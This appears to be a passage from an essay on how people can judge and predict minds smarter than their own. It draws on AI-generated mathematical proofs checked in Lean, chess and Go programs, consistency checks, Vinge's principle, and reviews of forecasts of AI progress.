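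Nobody could try every possible match, so the proof uses a quantity that two spaces must share if they match smoothly, and shows that the exotic sphere and the ordinary one don't share it. OpenAI released this argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps, so checking the proof requires no insight into why it works. According to a public report cited by GeekRadar, the checking program accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms and has no gaps. The accompanying papers go further and argue, for example, that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof does not cover that result.

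Even specialists now rely on the checker. One of the papers proves the result differently, using a theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but noted that this second proof had no Lean version yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison was joking, but also started a project to write the Lean version.

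A program can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. If a faulty definition of "sphere" accidentally included a doughnut, Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42 per cent of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three results and repaired 14, counting those with and without Lean proofs. Comparing two statements is much easier than finding a proof, but the person who does it has to understand the question.

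### A discovery that no computer could demonstrate

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Checking one combination is quick, but each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. According to the hypothesis, any method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI's model found a method whose worst-case running time grows more slowly.

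People could recognise the discovery only through a proof, because running the method would never have revealed it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store such an input. Szeider also compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct. The Lean statement uses a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

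In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote, "I have not verified the proof myself", but considered it safe to assume that the exponential time hypothesis was false. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, he could already point to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that aimed for simplicity. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an 18-page elementary proof a month later, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

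The simpler proofs are evidence that the model was ahead of humans in finding the result, but that humans could understand it. However, Mazor and Pass, who credit themselves with the main ideas, say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

### From a right answer to a strong mind

A correct proof shows that a machine solved one problem. To conclude that the machine is better than people at mathematics, a judge also needs to know how hard the problem was for people and how often the machine fails. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that the same achievement by a person "would be an instant Fields Medal", the field's best-known prize. Mathematicians knew how hard the problem was because they had long tried and failed to solve it, but they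 would have no such history of attempts for a question that people had never thought to ask.

The model's failures are less visible than its successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 major open problems. The 372 results OpenAI released amount to about 9 per cent of that total, and not all of them were full solutions. No human mathematician could match that record, but someone who saw only the successes would think the model far more reliable than it was.

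Sometimes people can also recognise the quality of the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer could appreciate how creative these uses were because he had worked with the method for years. A trick that was new to everyone would have been harder to judge.

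### Being right and being understood

For most of the history of mathematics, a person who proved a difficult theorem almost always understood it. The 2027 programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

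STOC now requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Each author may submit no more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

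The rules are a precaution, and the number of submissions doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their papers. But such rules would have little purpose if a correct proof still showed that its author understood it. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a similar proposal from theorists, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

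A result can be certain before anyone has understood it. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report, that no mathematician had fully checked Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP by hand when the report appeared, although the proof had a Lean version. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours after Anthropic's. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, so each is some evidence for the other.

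Understanding still matters for what people do next. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could put them to many other uses, some practical. A checked proof establishes only that the theorem is true. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) adds that people have to decide which theorems are important, because proving a hard one no longer settles that.

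### What people have learned from stronger players

Board games show whether people can learn from a mind they already know is better. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Schut and colleagues looked inside the program for chess concepts that people didn't have. They compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to find what was new, and kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system.

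The researchers then tested how well four of the world's best grandmasters chose moves in positions that called for the new concepts. The grandmasters studied examples of AlphaZero's play for a fixed time, and all four did better when they tried again.

The experiment is only modest evidence that people can learn such concepts. It had four participants, and if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice with this type of position could also have helped them. The experiment also used concepts that the researchers could represent in a simple mathematical form, which may be the easiest ones to teach.

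A much larger study looked at Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's choice, which required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns, or about 10,000 for each move.

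Scientific American reports on a study that found the quality of Go players' decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart sooner from the moves of earlier games. Before AlphaGo, their new moves had been worse than familiar ones on average, but the later improvement came with more novel play.

Players may simply have memorised a program's usual openings. The grader was also a program, so it would give high marks to moves like its own. That isn't a serious problem for the grades, since such programs beat every human and have a good record of evaluating moves. But memorised moves would also score well, so the study can't show how well players understood their better moves. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

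In both games, people recognised the stronger player from its results and only later learned part of the knowledge behind its play. Neither study shows how much of that knowledge people could eventually learn.

### Looking for contradictions

Without a contest or a proof, a judge can still look for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested AI systems by asking related questions whose answers had to be consistent. For example, the world record in the 100 metres cannot get slower. If a model predicts a record of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, a judge can tell before 2030 that at least one prediction is wrong.

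Fluri and colleagues found errors of this kind in GPT-4's forecasts of sports records. They also found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. An AI system making legal decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record. The researchers didn't need to know the right decision to see that something had gone wrong.

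Consistency checks can't prove that an answer is correct. A forecaster who says that no record will ever change again is consistent but almost certainly wrong. A map on which every distance is 10 per cent too long passes any test that only compares its distances with one another. A failed check shows that the answers conflict, but not which one to reject.

Consistency also does not show which of two minds is stronger. A chess program that contradicts itself on a few positions can still beat a person who never does. Consistency is useful evidence mainly when a judge has tried many different checks that the mind could not easily have prepared for.

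### Superiority that people would not see

Even in mathematics, people could fail to see how far ahead a mind is. If two machines prove the same theorem, the proof checker Lean will accept both proofs, although one machine might be able to prove a hundred harder theorems. Judges can tell the machines apart by setting harder problems for as long as they can think of them. After that, they would have to let the machines set problems for each other, which is close to holding a contest.

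Some of a stronger mind's best answers would look like mistakes to a weaker one. Experts could find errors in physics answer keys by redoing the calculations, but strategic advice often involves no calculation to redo. If a government rejects a machine's brilliant plan because it seems foolish, the government never sees the plan work, and the machine's record does not improve.

People would also fail to recognise answers to questions they can't formulate, because they wouldn't understand them. If cognitive closure is real, a machine could settle such a question and supply a formal proof that a proof-checking program would accept, but nobody could read the proved statement and say what the machine had discovered. People might still notice a practical consequence, such as a device that works for reasons they can't follow.

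A judge who can't check a machine's answers about ethics, politics or long-term strategy must rely on its record in subjects where checks exist, such as theorems, forecasts and designs. This reasoning has some force for people, because their abilities tend to correlate. But a machine with uneven abilities could be superhuman at everything people can check and poor at what they can't, and its record would look the same as that of a machine that was superb at both.

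## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than one's own

Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while still at school, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). Its hero is a surgically altered chimpanzee with human-level intelligence, according to Wikipedia. Vinge thought the important story was the sequel, about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

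An author can spend a month writing a reply that a character gives at once, but this only makes the character think faster than the author. Vinge concluded that writers can't extrapolate past the point where minds greater than their own appear.

### The argument for Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play those moves and do at least as well. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. This includes its programmers, who had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

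The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition.

The argument fails in simple games. In tic-tac-toe, a child who knows perfect play can predict a superintelligence's move whenever only one move avoids a loss. Chess is complicated enough for the argument to apply. It has about 10^40 legal positions, and Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, note that even the best chess programs can't identify the best move in most of them.

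It also fails if the predictor is allowed to run the program. A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether people could predict Deep Blue by doing its calculations on paper. They could in principle, although working through one second of its search would take years. Anyone with a second computer and a copy of the program can predict its moves quickly, provided the program makes no random choices. Arbital excludes this by specifying prediction without machine aid. Yampolskiy's proof still holds for the person and the computer together, since they play as well as the program. But the person has learned nothing about chess, just as Jones learned nothing by copying one grandmaster's moves against another.

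Someone who can predict a better strategy may not use it. A comment on *more on predicting agents* imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each knows what the other will do and thinks it a mistake. This does not refute the principle, which concerns what a predictor could do. The post also suggests comparing agents' intelligence by which of them can predict the other, but another commenter points out that a random number generator would then be the smartest agent.

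### How often the moves coincide

Vinge's principle rules out predicting every move by a smarter player, but not predicting most of them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the choices of chess programs with the moves amateurs had made in the same positions. One version of the program Leela chose the amateur's move 40 per cent of the time, whether the player's rating was 1100, 1500 or 1900, and the best-matching version did so 46 per cent of the time. Amateurs who guessed that Leela would play their own move would therefore have been right just as often. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

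Strittmatter and colleagues measured something close to how often a chess program picks the same move as a grandmaster. They studied more than 100,000 moves by players rated 2,500 or higher, leaving out the first fifteen moves of each game, which players often prepare in advance. They set one program to roughly the players' strength and used a much stronger one to grade its moves and the players' moves. In 60 per cent of positions, the two moves were equally good. The share of identical moves could be lower, because different moves can be equally good. In Wizwand's *Human move prediction on bullet decision points 12,000 balanced (Elo 2700+)*, a table of test results, the best score for a program predicting top players' exact moves in very fast games is 56.8 per cent.

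Someone who has an even chance of guessing each move in a game is very unlikely to predict the whole game. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is about one in a trillion.

When someone guesses a stronger chess player's moves, the correct guesses are probably the easy ones. The computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan explains in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) that the further the best move is ahead of the alternatives, the more likely a strong player is to find it. Such moves reveal little about what makes one strong player better than another. Some wrong guesses don't matter, because a chess program gives its top two moves the same value in 8 to 10 per cent of positions (Regan, *Four Data Science Curveballs*, 2016). The remaining wrong guesses include failures to predict the moves that give the stronger player the advantage.

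### The RandomBlue example

People who can't predict a player's moves may still know who will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the outcome it will reach. A thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue shows how this uncertainty and confidence are compatible.

Suppose you are playing black against Deep Blue. White has 20 legal first moves, and for simplicity we assume it has 20 on every later turn too. You give each move a 5 per cent chance. Your predictions are vague but accurate in one sense, because events that you call 5 per cent likely happen one time in 20. You would make the same predictions for RandomBlue, which chooses each move by rolling a 20-sided die.

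| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance you give each legal move | 5% | 5% |
| Result you expect | You lose | You win |
| What you think of a strange move | Probably better than it looks | Probably a mistake |

You would face the same contrast if you made better guesses and RandomBlue picked its moves with the probabilities you gave them.

You can make the same kind of prediction about people opening a door with a four-digit code. If you don't know the code, you give every digit a 10 per cent chance at each press, whether a resident or a stranger is pressing the keys. Yet you expect the resident to get in, while the stranger has one chance in 10,000. The resident's choices depend on a code that is hidden from you, whereas Deep Blue's depend on which moves lead to a win, which follows from the rules of chess but is beyond your ability to calculate.

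Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason. Before seeing it played, you would have given such a sacrifice a 5 per cent chance of being brilliant and a 95 per cent chance of being a blunder. Suppose Deep Blue plays 80 per cent of the brilliant sacrifices available to it and 1 per cent of the blunders. In 10,000 such positions, it would play 400 of the 500 brilliant sacrifices and 95 of the 9,500 blunders, so a sacrifice that it plays has an 81 per cent chance of being brilliant. RandomBlue is equally likely to play an available sacrifice of either kind, so the chance for its sacrifices stays at 5 per cent.

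Deep Blue plays a move only if its calculations rank that move above every alternative. So if it plays a different move from the one you thought best, you should think better of its move and worse of yours.

How likely a strange move is to be a good one depends on the player's record and circumstances. Strittmatter and colleagues found that grandmasters who were behind departed more often from the standard set by a chess program of similar strength, and got better results than the program. Those who were short of time also departed from it more often, but got worse results. If a machine's abilities are uneven, a strange action outside its strong subjects may just be an error.

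### What it takes to predict an outcome

When a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict each turn. The friend doesn't need to be very intelligent for this to be true. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. In both cases, the actions change with the circumstances to produce the same result.

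The prediction depends on knowing the goal. If the friend is secretly driving you to a surprise party, you will be wrong about the destination, however well they drive. Even when you know the goal, you may not know how it will be reached. Yampolskiy points out that many paths lead to any desired result and that most have harmful side effects. A driver determined to reach the airport on time might run red lights. Some goals, such as "make the world better", are so vague that it is unclear what would count as success.

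Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion that people could predict a superintelligence's goals from the values of whoever creates it. There may be only a few plausible sets of values, each leading to a recognisable kind of future. Such a prediction works only if the creators give the machine the values they intend.

The agent must also be good enough at the task to overcome whatever opposes it. In chess, Elo ratings measure skill relative to other players. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) lists the program Stockfish 16 at 3,544 and puts world-championship strength at about 2,800. If the two ratings are comparable, the program should score about 99 per cent against a player of that strength, and this estimate doesn't require predicting any of its moves.

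That confidence doesn't extend beyond chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. We also can't tell from a machine's strong record in mathematics whether it would succeed at running a business, even if we know that this is its goal.

Finally, the problem has to leave room for a smarter agent to do better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps improving the result. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people can already play it perfectly. Guessing a long random password isn't either, because a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next, so a superintelligence would do hardly any better than a person.

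It can be hard to tell how much room for improvement is left. *Just how good are modern chess computers* discusses programs that start with some of their pieces missing. The author suspects that a program trained for such games would win easily. Someone who had only seen ordinary programs lose these games might wrongly conclude that no amount of skill could make up for the missing pieces.

### Predictions without a known goal

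People can infer some things about a smarter mind even if they don't know its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example in which people find a giant alien machine with rigid metal pipes and superconducting cables that carry electricity efficiently. They could conclude that its designers were highly intelligent and needed energy for some unknown purpose. Such an arrangement is very unlikely to arise by chance, which is also the idea behind optimisation power. The finders could recognise it because energy and materials are useful for almost any large project.

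Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This assumes it has a goal that more matter and energy would serve. A superintelligence that only wanted to prove one theorem might stop when it had a proof. If several superintelligences competed, Bostrom expects that we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

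A more modest prediction is that a smarter agent will avoid mistakes you can identify in advance. Arbital calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake you can predict. If one of Deep Blue's moves would let you checkmate it immediately, you can be confident it won't play that move. Ruling out five of 20 equally likely moves this way raises the chance of each remaining one from 5 to about 6.7 per cent, but doesn't identify which one it will play. Ruling out moves also requires care, because a brilliant queen sacrifice looks like a mistake too.

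### Limits that bind any mind

A few predictions hold for every mind, however intelligent. The most secure come from mathematics. For example, no player can force a win from a chess position that is a draw under perfect play. There must also be a limit to how well chess can be played, but it is hard to estimate. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about Regan's research, reported that his model put this limit below a rating of 3,500. Ten years later, Regan listed three programs rated above that. The ratings may not be fully comparable, but an estimated limit is less reliable than a proved one.

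Chaotic systems set another limit, because small errors in measuring them grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely would allow ten more doublings and extend the forecast by only 20 days. Measuring it a million times as precisely would extend it by 40. Yampolskiy cites research showing that some processes are predictable in outline even when the only way to know the details is to let them run. Similarly, we can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next year, but we know summer will be warmer than winter.

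Missing data also limit every mind. Nobody can reconstruct the exact words of a lost book if no copy, quotation or description of it survives.

These limits apply to particular ways of reaching a goal, and a smarter mind might find a different way. Arbital notes that a machine playing tic-tac-toe against a person might win by distracting or corrupting the opponent. Likewise, a mind unable to forecast the weather could still prepare for every kind of weather.

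The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. No chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. But a chemist in 1850 who concluded that nobody could ever make gold would have been wrong, because nuclear reactions can do it. Arbital discusses how well people in the tenth century could have set limits on twentieth-century technology. Someone from the eleventh century might not even recognise the plans for an air conditioner as a way to cool a room. We know far more physics than they did, so the limits we set deserve more trust, but they are less certain than the rules of a game.

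### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The predictions discussed so far are about what a mind will do, given its abilities. Predicting which abilities future AI systems will have, and when, is a separate problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
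|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
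| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but his forecasts were still too low on both tests. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also did well on time horizons, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

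Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test roughly doubles the odds of success, as going from 10 to 20 per cent does, even though the gain looks small.

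The forecasts in the table are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depended on how fast a few companies' models improved. When the models improved faster than expected, the forecasts were all too low for the same reason, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and some of his own were informal.

Forecasters have made errors of similar size in the other direction. In the late 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, call this prediction excessively optimistic, since no computer did so until 1997. Simon's forecast was about 29 years too early, and the AI researchers' median for mathematics was about 28 years too late. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's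 AI skeptic predictions been?*, mentions an earlier review that found futurists' predictions, including optimistic ones, generally wrong in both results and reasoning.

The recent record is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will need decades to do some particular thing, but it isn't evidence that every ability will arrive early. The forecasters were also predicting scores on existing tests, for systems that developers would build in familiar ways within a year or two. They correctly predicted that the scores would rise but misjudged how fast.

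For minds much further off, people can't list all the abilities to forecast, because some may be things nobody has thought of doing. A more general measure of progress, such as perplexity, doesn't solve this, because, as Yudkowsky remarked, nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The forecasts about GDP were right even though many of those about ability were wrong, so people could know what a smarter mind can do and still not know how soon it would change the world around it.
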